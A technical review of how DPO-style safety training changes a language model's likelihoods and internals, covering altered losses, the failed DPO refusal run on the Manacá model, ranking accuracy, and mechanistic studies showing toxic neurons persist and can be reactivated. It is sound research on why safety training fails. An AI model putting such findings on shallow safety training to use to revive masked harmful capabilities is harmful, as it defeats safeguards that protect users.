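*Suan* (2026) tracked the likelihood of chosen answers during safety training of Gemma 2, a newer generation of the Gemma models. It fell markedly under both DPO and SafeDPO, a variant for safety data. The paper associates such drift with needless refusals and less useful answers, whereas Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT refused less after training. A fall in the likelihood of chosen refusals can therefore accompany too many refusals or too few, and developers can tell which has occurred only by sampling the trained model's answers.

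## Altered objectives that limit the fall of both responses

Razin and colleagues got their best refusal rates by changing the training pairs. Other groups have changed the DPO loss itself, either to keep the chosen answer's likelihood up or to penalize the rejected answer less. Their losses keep chosen answers more likely than plain DPO does, and some also reduce the drop in the likelihood of rejected answers. But the main evaluations measured helpfulness, knowledge and reasoning, so the effect on harmful output is unknown.

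### Four changes to one formula

DPO-Positive, an early altered objective proposed by Pal and colleagues in 2024, adds a penalty with strength λ whenever the chosen answer's likelihood falls below its reference value. *DPO-Shift* instead multiplies the rejected answer's term by a number f between 0 and 1. *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the same term by g, the gap between the scores that a reward model gives the two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bounded loss of Cho and colleagues replaces the rejected answer's probability with a mixture of its current value, with weight λ, and its reference value, with weight 1 − λ.

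All these losses have the form −log σ(β × gap). Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the changes in the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers from the reference model. The table gives each gap and the loss at β = 0.1 for the two outcomes to which plain DPO assigns the same loss. The column headings give Δ⁺ and then Δ⁻, in nats.

| Loss | Gap | Loss at +2 and −8 | Loss at −20 and −30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ | 0.31 | 0.31 |
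| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ − λ × max(0, −Δ⁺) | 0.31 | 9.00 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | Δ⁺ − f × Δ⁻ | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| MaPPO, g = 0.9 | Δ⁺ − g × Δ⁻ | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| MaPPO, g = 0.04 | Δ⁺ − g × Δ⁻ | 0.58 | 2.02 |
| Bounded, λ = 0.5 | Δ⁺ − log(λ × exp(Δ⁻) + 1 − λ) | 0.57 | 2.07 |

Every loss starts at 0.69, so a higher value means the outcome counts as worse than no training. DPO-Shift at 0.95 still gives the second outcome almost as low a loss as plain DPO does.

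In plain DPO, the gradients with respect to the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities are equal in size. DPO-Positive at λ = 5 makes the chosen answer's gradient six times as large as the rejected one's while the chosen answer is below its reference level, and otherwise behaves like DPO. DPO-Shift and MaPPO shrink the rejected answer's gradient by multiplying it by f and g, respectively. Under the bounded loss, the factor multiplying this gradient shrinks as the rejected answer's log-probability falls. At λ = 0.5, the factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 after a fall of 2 nats, and 0.007 after a fall of 5 nats.

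Cho and colleagues point out that DPO-Positive can still reach its minimum by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero. In the second outcome above, if the rejected answer's log-probability fell by 130 nats instead of 30, the larger drop would cancel the penalty and bring the loss back to 0.31. DPO-Shift and MaPPO can also be minimized this way whenever f or g is above zero.

With the bounded loss, a fall in the rejected answer's probability can widen the gap between the two answers by at most 0.69 nats at λ = 0.5. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair whose loss falls at every step, the chosen answer keeps at least 1 − λ of its reference probability. The guarantee is weaker with many pairs, because the average loss can fall while one pair's loss rises. A drawback for safety training is that once a harmful answer's log-probability has fallen by about 5 nats, lowering it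 further barely reduces the loss.

### The balance between the two pushes

How much support does the chosen answer need? Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write one training step on a pair as:

d⁺ × s⁺ − d⁻ × s⁻

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the gradients of the two answers' log-likelihoods with respect to the model's parameters. The loss enters only through the weights d⁺ and d⁻. For small steps, the log-likelihoods change at these rates:

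chosen: d⁺ × ‖s⁺‖² − d⁻ × (s⁺ · s⁻)

rejected: d⁺ × (s⁺ · s⁻) − d⁻ × ‖s⁻‖²

The product s⁺ · s⁻ is usually positive, so pushing the rejected answer down drags the chosen one down, and raising the chosen answer lifts the rejected one. Let ρ be the cosine similarity of the two gradients and R the length of s⁻ divided by that of s⁺. The chosen answer holds or rises while the rejected one holds or falls if:

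ρ × R ≤ d⁺/d⁻ ≤ R/ρ

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. If ρ is 0.8 and R is 1.5, the band runs from 1.2 to about 1.9. Plain DPO has a ratio of 1, which is below the band, so both answers become less likely. DPO-Shift has a ratio of 1.25 at f = 0.8, which is inside the band. At f = 0.5 its ratio is 2, which is above the band, so both answers become more likely. MaPPO on a near tie with g = 0.04 has a ratio of 25, also above the band. In a safety pair, a ratio above the band makes the harmful answer more likely.

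The more similar the two answers' gradients are, the narrower the band of weights that makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. If ρ is negative, any positive weights do this. A refusal and dangerous instructions probably have less similar gradients than two refusals do, so they may need less correction. But the analysis covers one pair at a time, and updates on other pairs also change both likelihoods.

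On the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, Chen and colleagues found that DPO and IPO often lowered the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected responses. CPO, a loss that adds an SFT term to the comparison, could raise both. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, an SFT term stopped refusals from falling, but it could also make the harmful answer in a pair more likely, as CPO could with rejected responses.

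To keep d⁺/d⁻ inside the band, Chen and colleagues rescale the two pushes during training so that the ratio stays close to R, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. This method, which they call reward calibration, made the desired pattern more common in models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, though sometimes only after an early phase in which the likelihood of the chosen answer fell.

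### Measured changes in likelihood

Lan and colleagues give the most detailed figures. They sampled eight answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as the pair. The table shows the average change in log-likelihood per token on held-out pairs, in nats, and the share of pairs in which both answers became less likely.

| Reward gap | Chosen: DPO | Chosen: MaPPO | Rejected: DPO | Rejected: MaPPO | Both fell: DPO | Both fell: MaPPO |
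|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | −0.183 | +0.030 | −0.435 | −0.076 | 75.9% | 22.6% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.156 | −0.008 | −0.503 | −0.249 | 55.4% | 15.5% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.126 | −0.050 | −0.577 | −0.434 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.091 | −0.085 | −0.687 | −0.648 | 6.5% | 4.4% |

For a 200-token rejected answer whose reward nearly equals the chosen answer's, these averages mean a fall of 87 nats under DPO and 15 under MaPPO. With the widest reward gaps, the falls are 137 and 130 nats. If the reward model scores safety well, a refusal paired with a harmful answer will have a wide gap, and MaPPO will lower the harmful answer's likelihood about as much as DPO does. Two similar refusals will have a narrow gap, so MaPPO will push the rejected one down only weakly. Training on such pairs made Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT refuse less, so MaPPO might prevent some of that damage.

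Some chosen answers lost much more likelihood than the average. In the widest-gap group, only 6.5% of chosen answers became less likely under DPO, yet the average log-likelihood across all chosen answers in the group still fell by 0.091 nats per token. The answers that became less likely must therefore have lost at least 1.4 nats per token on average.

In one published pair that shows how large a fall can be, the prompt asks how long a printer takes to print 200 pages. Both answers are correct, with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91.

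| Model | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −14.3 | −43.4 |
| After DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 |
| After MaPPO | −10.4 | −321.1 |

MaPPO kept the chosen answer likely, but the rejected answer's log-likelihood still fell by 278 nats. With g = 0.04, the loss on this pair would give lowering the rejected answer only 4% of the weight it gives raising the chosen one, so most of the fall probably came from training on other pairs. The weight a loss puts on an answer is therefore a poor predictor of how far that answer's likelihood will fall.

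Cho and colleagues report only the direction of the changes in likelihood. In their 100-epoch run on a small Qwen model, DPO lowered the likelihood of both chosen and rejected answers, while DPO-Positive, the bounded loss and DPO with an SFT term made the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The average KL divergence from the reference model was 372 under DPO, 347 with the SFT term, 240 under DPO-Positive and 177 under the bounded loss. When asked to solve x² + 3 = 12, the bounded model answered 3 or −3, the DPO-Positive model answered 0.8, and the model with the SFT term wrote endless fractions.

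A toy experiment in the same paper tracked the probability of answers outside the preference pairs. DPO-Positive kept the chosen answer's probability from falling but barely raised it, and for some prompts the probability lost by the rejected answer went to answers that were neither chosen nor rejected. Keeping one refusal from becoming less likely therefore does not ensure that the probability lost by a harmful response goes to other refusals.

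### Chosen likelihood against margin

Lowering the rejected answer's likelihood less strongly also weakens the contrast that DPO is meant to teach. *DPO-Shift* analyzes this trade-off for a single training step. After that step, the chosen answer's log-likelihood differs from its value under DPO by (1 − f) × u₁, and a smoothed measure of how often the margin is positive differs by (1 − f) × u₂. The sign of u₁ depends on whether the two answers' gradients point in similar directions, and the sign of u₂ depends on whether their inner product exceeds the squared length of the rejected answer's gradient.

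The paper estimated both quantities on UltraFeedback's test set, using Llama 3-8B after SFT. Across pairs, u₁ averaged 4.84 × 10⁸ and was positive for 71.4%, while u₂ averaged −4.28 × 10⁹ and was negative for 81.7%. The magnitudes mean little because they omit the learning rate, but the signs show that a lower f usually helps the likelihood of the chosen answer and hurts the margin.

Full training runs followed the same pattern. As f rose from 0.5 to 0.95, the model ranked more test pairs correctly, but the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected answers fell. Even the small change to f = 0.99 made chosen answers visibly more likely than under DPO, with almost the same margins.

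*DPO-Shift* plots these likelihoods without tabulating them, but it gives the perplexity of chosen test answers, which is e raised to the average loss in nats per token. Perplexity was 4.475 at f = 0.95 and 19.0 under DPO, so the loss was about 1.45 nats per token lower at f = 0.95, or 289 nats lower for a 200-token answer. Raising f to 1.05 made the model produce unreadable text.

The best balance seems to be close to plain DPO, judging by scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions whose answers a judge model grades out of 10. Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.12 at f = 0.5, 6.74 at f = 0.9 and 6.44 at f = 0.95. The drop between the last two suggests that the scores are somewhat noisy. For Qwen 2-7B, no fixed f beat DPO's 6.88, but raising f gradually from 0.95 to 1 during training gave 7.04.

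### The missing test on harmful prompts

The other evaluations also used mostly ordinary requests. Lan and colleagues tested MaPPO mainly on MT-Bench and two other measures of answer quality. MaPPO raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate on one of these, AlpacaEval 2.0, from 18.2% to 30.6%. Cho and colleagues tested instruction following and school mathematics. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27.2 on instruction following when trained with the bounded loss, 26.5 with DPO-Positive and 25.3 with DPO.

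Chen and colleagues came closer to safety training, since some of their runs used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, but they tested those models on knowledge and reasoning. Their largest gains are also weak evidence about preference learning. Reward calibration raised the average score of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B from 24.3 to 36.4, but the uncalibrated model had apparently collapsed. It got only 22.7% on a multiple-choice science test, about what guessing would give. In Mistral runs that had not collapsed, calibration changed the score by less than half a point.

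These results do not show whether a smaller fall in the rejected answer's likelihood means more or fewer harmful outputs. Ren and Sutherland found that paraphrases of the rejected answer become less likely along with it, so reducing its likelihood by less could leave those paraphrases more likely. But a loss that keeps refusals likely could leave less probability for harmful answers outside the pairs. The fall in the rejected answer's likelihood is not enough to determine the overall effect, because one text holds a negligible share of the total probability of harmful answers.

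Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment cannot settle it either, because they did not report the rejected answers' likelihoods.

Helpfulness scores are a weak substitute for a safety test because the effect of the lost probability depends on the prompt. If the prompt asks for a holiday plan, the probability may move to another reasonable plan, which will hardly change the score. If the prompt asks how to build a weapon, the probability may move from a refusal to working instructions, and a benchmark without such prompts will not detect this.

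## Manacá: perfect training margins and unchanged answers

The modified losses of Cho, Lan and their colleagues try to keep chosen answers likely while the margin grows. Plain DPO did this in a safety run on Manacá, a Brazilian Portuguese model. The chosen refusals became more likely, the rejected harmful answers became less likely, and almost every training pair had a positive margin. Yet the model refused none of the 16 harmful requests that its developers then tried. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports this run and two other failed attempts at DPO.

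### Three attempts at DPO

Manacá is a language model with 1.72 billion parameters that Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing trained from scratch. Before safety training, it complied with nearly every harmful request. The developers tried DPO twice on the first generation of the model and once on the second.

| Attempt | Preference pairs | Margin | Training accuracy | Refusals on held-out harmful requests |
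|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, off-policy | From the harmful part of GigaVerbo, a Portuguese text collection | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| First generation, on-policy, 24 steps | Refusals chosen over the model's own harmful answers | 0.006 | 0.56 | Not reported |
| First generation, on-policy, 153 steps | As above | 1.03 | About 1.0 | 0 of 16 |
| Second generation, third-party pairs | About 28,400 harmless and harmful pairs, plus a second public data set | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

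Accuracy here is the share of training pairs with a positive margin. Menezes and colleagues say only that the off-policy attempt "over-optimized" and that the third-party pairs did not make the model safer. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the 153-step run.

That run used β = 0.1 and ended with a chosen reward of +0.85, so the rejected reward must have been about −0.18. On average, the refusals gained 8.5 nats of log-likelihood, making them about 5,000 times more likely, while the harmful answers lost 1.8 nats, making them about 6 times less likely. Ren and Sutherland saw a much larger fall on general data, where rejected answers lost roughly 120 nats.

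Only accuracy has a maximum of 1, so the margin that Menezes and colleagues call perfect could have been larger. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), DPO margins reached 465 on one set of mathematics problems and 257 on another after 3,000 steps, while IPO margins ended at 0.4 and 8.5. At a margin of 1.03, the loss on a pair is still 0.31, compared with 0.69 at the start, so longer training might have changed Manacá's answers.

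Rounding does not explain the result. DPO trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and merging an adapter into a model can round away small changes. But when the developers loaded the adapter without merging it, the model still refused none of four prompts from its training data.

### How much 16 prompts can show

With no refusals in 16 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from 0 to 19%, using the Wilson method that Menezes and colleagues use elsewhere. For the four training prompts, it runs from 0 to 49%. DPO could therefore have raised the refusal rate to 10% without producing a refusal in these tests. The tests are still good evidence that DPO did not make the model refuse most harmful requests.

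The developers later expanded the test to 218 harmful requests, but they do not report running any of the DPO models on the expanded version. If a model had refused none of the 218 requests, the upper limit on its refusal rate would have been below 2%.

### What SFT on refusals achieved

In both generations, the developers then used SFT on refusals, mixing in general instruction data and helpful answers to harmless requests so that the model would not refuse everything. In the first generation, this raised refusals of held-out harmful requests from 0% to 75% and needless refusals of harmless requests from 2.9% to 8.8%, according to *Manacá-1B-Instruct* on Hugging Face.

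The second generation took three rounds. All of them used 1,539 refusal examples built from 465 harmful prompts.

| Round | General data in the mix | Refusals of 16 harmful requests | Refusals of 34 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 10.6% | 100% | 50.0% |
| v3 | 48.7% | 87.5% | 23.5% |
| v4 | 48.3% | 93.8% | 11.8% |

The last round also included more examples of helping people in a crisis. On the larger test, v4 refused 97.2% of the 218 harmful requests (interval 94.1% to 98.7%) and 9.2% of the 184 harmless ones. Before this training, the second-generation model refused about 1–3% of the harmful requests. The developers read the six answers that their automatic check had not counted as refusals and found only one real safety failure.

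The SFT and DPO runs used different data and training settings, so they are not a controlled comparison. But SFT worked on both generations of the model, which shows that the model could learn to refuse.

### A 10-nat gap and an unchanged opening

DPO scores the tenth word of a refusal as if the model had already written the first nine. When the model writes its own answer, it reaches those later words only if it begins with words that lead to a refusal. Menezes and colleagues argue that DPO improved the scores of the two texts without changing how the model begins its answer.

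An invented example with the same average changes shows how that can happen. The refusal has 40 tokens and opens with "Desculpe" ("Sorry"), while the harmful answer has 300 tokens and opens with "Claro" ("Sure"). The table gives log-probabilities in nats, with the probabilities of the opening words in brackets.

| Part of the text | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, "Desculpe" | −6.2 (0.002) | −4.7 (0.009) | +1.5 |
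| Refusal, other 39 tokens | −31.2 | −24.2 | +7.0 |
| Harmful answer, "Claro" | −0.03 (0.970) | −0.04 (0.963) | −0.01 |
| Harmful answer, other 299 tokens | −149.5 | −151.3 | −1.8 |

The gap between the two texts widens by 10.3 nats, which gives a margin of 1.03. "Claro" remains the most likely opening by a factor of more than 100. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model never starts with "Desculpe". If it samples, there is about an 87% chance that none of 16 answers will start with "Desculpe".

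The same margin could also come with a large change in behaviour. If "Desculpe" had started at a probability of 0.0001 and the whole margin had come from its log-probability rising by 8.5 nats, its probability would have reached 0.49. Menezes and colleagues do not report first-token probabilities for the DPO runs, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

This would also help explain why SFT succeeded. SFT keeps raising the probability of a refusal's first token until the model predicts it. DPO's updates on a pair shrink as the margin grows, even if nearly all of the margin comes from later tokens.

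The result is also evidence against reweighting. If training had raised the likelihood of every refusal and lowered that of every harmful answer by the average amounts measured on the pairs, the odds of refusing would have grown by a factor of about 30,000. A model that had refused one request in a thousand would then refuse about 97% of them, and sixteen prompts are enough to rule that out. The change must have been largely specific to the training texts, unless the model initially refused only around one request in a million.

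### Does more weight on the opening help?

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, also trace the problem to the opening tokens. DPO's implicit reward counts every token equally, so a few decisive words at the start of a long answer have little effect on its total. To address this, they cut the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one.

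The safety test used PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and about 500 harmful requests from AdvBench, with the classifier Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The share of safe answers rose from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama-3-8B. The loss was the same in both cases, so the increase came from changing which tokens it covered.

Another experiment in the paper makes it less certain that the opening was responsible. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of helpfulness, Mistral-7B scored 12.9% with ordinary DPO. Cutting each answer to a quarter of its length should have put far more weight on the opening, but it raised the score only to 14.1%. Cutting both answers to the same length raised it to 24.7%. Removing the difference in length may have mattered more than emphasizing the first words, at least for helpfulness. Xiao and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on harmful requests.

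### Ranking accuracy

A pair can have a positive margin even if the rejected answer is still much more likely than the chosen one. Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen answer the higher likelihood, is therefore stricter than the accuracy in DPO logs.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports it for four released chat models on AlpacaFarm, where several people judged each pair. The last column gives the accuracy that perfect training would reach at a typical β.

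| Model | Ranking accuracy | After dividing log-likelihood by length | Perfect training, no length adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

Guessing would give about 50%, and even the adjusted figures are barely above that. The unadjusted figures are lower partly because people tend to prefer longer answers, which usually have a lower likelihood.

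This happens because the reference model gives many rejected answers a higher likelihood than the preferred ones. If the rejected answer starts c nats ahead, DPO corrects the ranking only once the margin reaches β × c. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1.03 corrects a lead of up to 10.3 nats, while a lead of 50 nats requires a margin of 5. When the researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, the loss fell steadily, but DPO rarely reversed a ranking. By the time Pythia-2.8B reached its lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the misranked training pairs.

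Newer measurements vary more. In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) tested four DPO models based on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs similar to the training data, ranking accuracy was between 65% and 82%. On RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of the answers, average accuracy was only 53% to 56%. The models had apparently learned to recognize style much better than substance, since they ranked about 90% of pairs correctly when the better answer also had the better style, but only 13% to 19% when it had the worse style.

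DPO can also improve rankings substantially. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained Ministral-8B to judge legal answers. On 373 test pairs, ranking accuracy was 56.8% before training, 60.3% after SFT and 72.7% after DPO. On a second set of 156 pairs, DPO reached 91.7%, compared with 58.3% for SFT. These models were tested on the same kind of legal pairs they had trained on, whereas the released chat models had probably trained on less data resembling AlpacaFarm.

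But better ranking does not guarantee better answers. During DPO on Pythia-2.8B, ranking accuracy and the share of answers that a judge preferred rose together at first. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the answers got worse, even though the loss on test pairs was still falling. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) found a similar trade-off between two DPO variants: one was better at telling familiar answers apart, and the other was better at writing answers.

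Ranking accuracy is even less useful for safety pairs in which a short refusal is paired with a long harmful answer. In the invented example, the refusal has a log-likelihood of −37 nats before any training and the harmful answer has −150, so the ranking is already correct. Yet the model opens with "Desculpe" only once in 500 answers. The harmful text has the lower likelihood because it is long and is only one of many ways to comply.

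### Reading a safety training log

A margin close to zero means that the model has hardly learned to separate the pairs. In Manacá's 24-step run, for example, the margin of 0.006 corresponds to a gap of only 0.06 nats. A larger margin shows only that the two sets of texts have moved apart in likelihood.

A growing margin does not show even whether harmful output rose or fell. The margin grew both in Manacá and in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but refusals stayed at zero in Manacá's 16-prompt test, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused far less often after Razin and colleagues' training. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations and found the sign of the chosen reward more useful than margin or accuracy for picking a model. A negative sign means that correct answers have become less likely. But Manacá's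 chosen reward was clearly positive, and its answers to harmful requests did not improve.

Developers can learn more by tracking the probability of refusal openings on held-out prompts, because a few sampled answers would miss a rise from 0.002 to 0.009. They still need to sample whole answers, since a model can apologize and then comply. They also need enough prompts to detect rare refusals. If a model refuses 5% of harmful requests, a test with 16 prompts has only a 56% chance of recording at least one refusal, while a test with 59 prompts has a 95% chance.

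## GPT-2: lower toxicity with toxic components left in place

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) traced what DPO changes inside a model. They used it to train GPT2-medium, a 355-million-parameter OpenAI model, to write less toxic text. Training barely changed the parts of the network that promote toxic words, but the model activated them less.

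### The training and its effect on toxicity

GPT2-medium continues text and was never trained to answer requests, so the experiment involved no refusals. The prompts were sentences from Wikipedia. The chosen response was the model's own continuation, and the rejected one was a continuation steered towards toxic language with a technique called PPLM. Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs, but training at β = 0.1 stopped improving the validation loss after about 6,700 of them. They later repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B.

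| Model | Toxicity, before → after | Perplexity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 0.453 → 0.208 | 21.7 → 23.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.359 → 0.138 | 6.10 → 6.59 |

Toxicity here is the average score from Perspective API, an automated detector, for continuations of 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text. It is not the share of continuations that were toxic, so it does not measure the total probability of harmful responses.

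The perplexity figures are for ordinary Wikipedia text. GPT-2's rise in perplexity means that the log-likelihood of this text fell by about 0.07 nats per token, or 15 nats over 200 tokens. As in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, text unrelated to the rejected answers also became somewhat less likely.

### One swear word on 295 prompts

Lee and colleagues tracked the probability of one word across GPT-2's layers, using 295 prompts for which the model's next word had been "sh*t". They applied the model's last step, which turns its internal numbers into token probabilities, to every intermediate layer as well. This shows how probable the word would be if the computation stopped there. They do not report how far the log-likelihood of the rejected continuations fell.

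The largest increases in the word's average probability all came from MLP blocks, one of the two main components of each layer. After DPO, the network raised the word's probability far less. The paper plots these probabilities without tabulating them, but it lists the five most likely next words for three prompts.

| Prompt | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| "Holy" | sh*t, crap, cow, hell, f*ck | cow, crap, Grail, sh*t, smokes |
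| "You are such a piece of" | sh*t, work, trash, garbage, a** | work, art, sh*t, trash, cake |
| "So I'm starting to think she's full of" | sh*t, it, crap, herself, something | it, herself, sh*t, surprises, crap |

In each case, the swear word dropped from first place but stayed in the top five, so sampling could still produce it. A harmless word that had ranked second or third moved into first place. That is a good outcome, but the lists give only ranks, and one would need the probabilities of several equally toxic words before and after DPO to tell whether it reweighted words by how toxic they are.

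### How the network promotes a toxic word

GPT-2 represents the text so far as a list of 1,024 numbers, called the residual stream, which each of its 24 layers updates. The final version of the list determines the scores of the possible next tokens. Every MLP block contains 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. A neuron works in three steps:

1. It takes the inner product of the residual stream x and its key vector.
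2. An activation function turns the result into the neuron's activation, m. Large positive results pass through almost unchanged, while negative ones end up at or slightly below zero.
3. The neuron adds m × v to the residual stream.

The key vector determines when a neuron activates, and the value vector determines which words it then promotes. For a token with embedding e, adding the activation m times the value vector v multiplies the token's probability, before rescaling, by exp(m × (e · v)). If e · v is 2 for a swear word, an activation of 1 multiplies the word's probability by 7.4, while an activation of 0.1 multiplies it by only 1.2. Lowering the activation from 1 to 0.1 therefore makes the word about six times less likely relative to unaffected words, without changing the value vector.

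To find the neurons that promote toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It separated toxic from non-toxic internet comments with 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. One in layer 19 promotes mainly swear words, and one in layer 12 promotes words such as "delusional" and "arrogant". Subtracting the layer-19 vector from the last layer's residual stream lowered the toxicity score to 0.305 without any training, which confirms that this direction affects what the model writes.

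### The shift that keeps toxic neurons off

For all the model's parameters, including the toxic key and value vectors, the vectors before and after DPO had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. This similarity alone is weak evidence that a capability survived, because a short run at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ would barely change the weights whatever the model learned. The activations are more informative. When the model continued the toxic prompts after DPO, the toxic neurons that had been active before DPO were much less active.

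According to Lee and colleagues, the residual stream is now shifted slightly when it reaches those neurons, which takes it out of the region where their key vectors activate them. Most of the shift comes from neurons in earlier layers that are nearly idle on these prompts. An idle neuron in GPT-2 has a small negative activation, so moving its value vector one way pushes the residual stream slightly the other way. For example, if 50,000 idle neurons each have an activation of −0.1 and each value vector moves by 0.0001 in the same direction, the residual stream moves by 0.5 in the opposite direction. No single weight has to change much, which also explains why the model's other abilities declined little.

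To test whether the toxic neurons still worked, Lee and colleagues amplified the key vectors of seven of them in the DPO model. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and perplexity did not rise, so the neurons were still usable. The test is weaker evidence that DPO had worked by avoiding them, because amplifying a few toxic neurons could make almost any model more toxic, however its toxicity had been lowered. In the formula above, a larger key vector does not change which inputs give a positive inner product, but it makes the neuron respond more strongly to them, possibly more strongly than it did before DPO.

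Llama-2-7B did not show the same displacement. Its MLP blocks have gates, which multiply each neuron's activation by a second number, and DPO lowered both factors for the toxic neurons. Reopening eight gates raised the toxicity score from 0.138 to 0.217, undoing 36% of DPO's reduction. Amplifying the other factor raised it to 0.244, undoing 48%. Much of the reduction in Llama therefore did not depend on those few neurons, or at least not on one factor alone.

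### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, tested the explanation on the same GPT-2 models with activation patching. They ran the original model but set chosen neurons to the activations they have after DPO. If those neurons were responsible for the whole effect, the patched model's toxicity score should be as low as the DPO model's. The last column below gives each change's reduction in the toxicity score as a share of DPO's reduction.

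| Change to the original GPT-2 | Toxicity | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 0% |
| 128 toxic neurons set to post-DPO activations | 0.404 | 20% |
| 128 toxic neurons switched off entirely | 0.409 | 18% |
| Two largest groups of contributing neurons patched | 0.239 | 87% |
| All four groups patched | 0.114 | 138% |
| DPO itself | 0.208 | 100% |

Switching the toxic neurons off entirely still left most of the toxicity in place. Yang and colleagues also summed each neuron's direct contribution in the probe's direction. By this measure, the toxic neurons whose activations DPO dampened accounted for only 4.9% of the total fall. Patching gives a higher figure, possibly because it also captures effects that pass through later layers.

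The rest of the fall came from small changes in about 57,500 neurons, or 58% of the total. Those that push towards toxicity became less active, and those that push away from it became more active. Yang and colleagues split each kind by whether the starting activation was positive or negative, which gives the four groups in the table.

Patching was likely to beat DPO because they selected only neurons that had moved away from toxicity during DPO. They left out the other 42%, many of which had moved towards it. The result shows that many small changes are enough to produce the effect, but not that the four groups are distinct mechanisms.

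An expanded version of the study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, appeared in 2025, with Andrew Lee, the first author of the original experiment, as a co-author. It also tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Across the four models, toxic neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. In the larger models, the contributing neurons were spread more evenly among the groups, with about a quarter in each for Llama.

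The original account's narrow claim, that DPO works by reducing the activity of a small set of toxic neurons, is wrong for most of the effect. Its broader claim survives, because both groups found small changes spread over the network and neither found that DPO had erased anything. Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring them back. They did not test that second claim by disrupting the network at random.

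All these percentages also depend on using one probe to represent toxicity as a whole. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, they found that the same neuron could reduce toxicity along one and increase it along another.

### Larger models and harmful requests

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to ordinary safety training in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They applied DPO to versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, using the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and tested them on harmful requests. They ranked neurons by how much DPO had changed their activations, without looking for toxic words. Then they patched the activations of the top 20,000 neurons into the pre-DPO model at each token of its answer.

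Those neurons made up 3% to 6% of the total in each model. Judging by the safety scores on BeaverTails, a set of harmful prompts, patching them recovered 81% of DPO's improvement in Gemma, 97% in Mistral and all of it in Llama. Patching random neurons from the same layers had no effect. On HarmBench, another set, patching the selected neurons recovered 71% to 82%. The effect seems more concentrated than the one Yang and colleagues found, although 20,000 neurons is still far more than 128 and the two studies selected neurons by different rules.

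The top safety neurons promote words unrelated to safety. Researchers could not have found these neurons the way Lee and colleagues found theirs, by searching for neurons that promote offensive or dangerous vocabulary. But the experiment cannot test whether DPO removes harmful components, because Chen and colleagues used a training method that only rescales activations and leaves the original weights unchanged.

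Two 2025 studies describe the change as even simpler. *Alignment is Localized* copied activations from a DPO-trained Llama-3.2-1B into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured the log-likelihoods of preferred and rejected answers. Most of the effect came from a few middle layers, and a small number of directions within those layers reproduced most of it. The study covers one pair of models.

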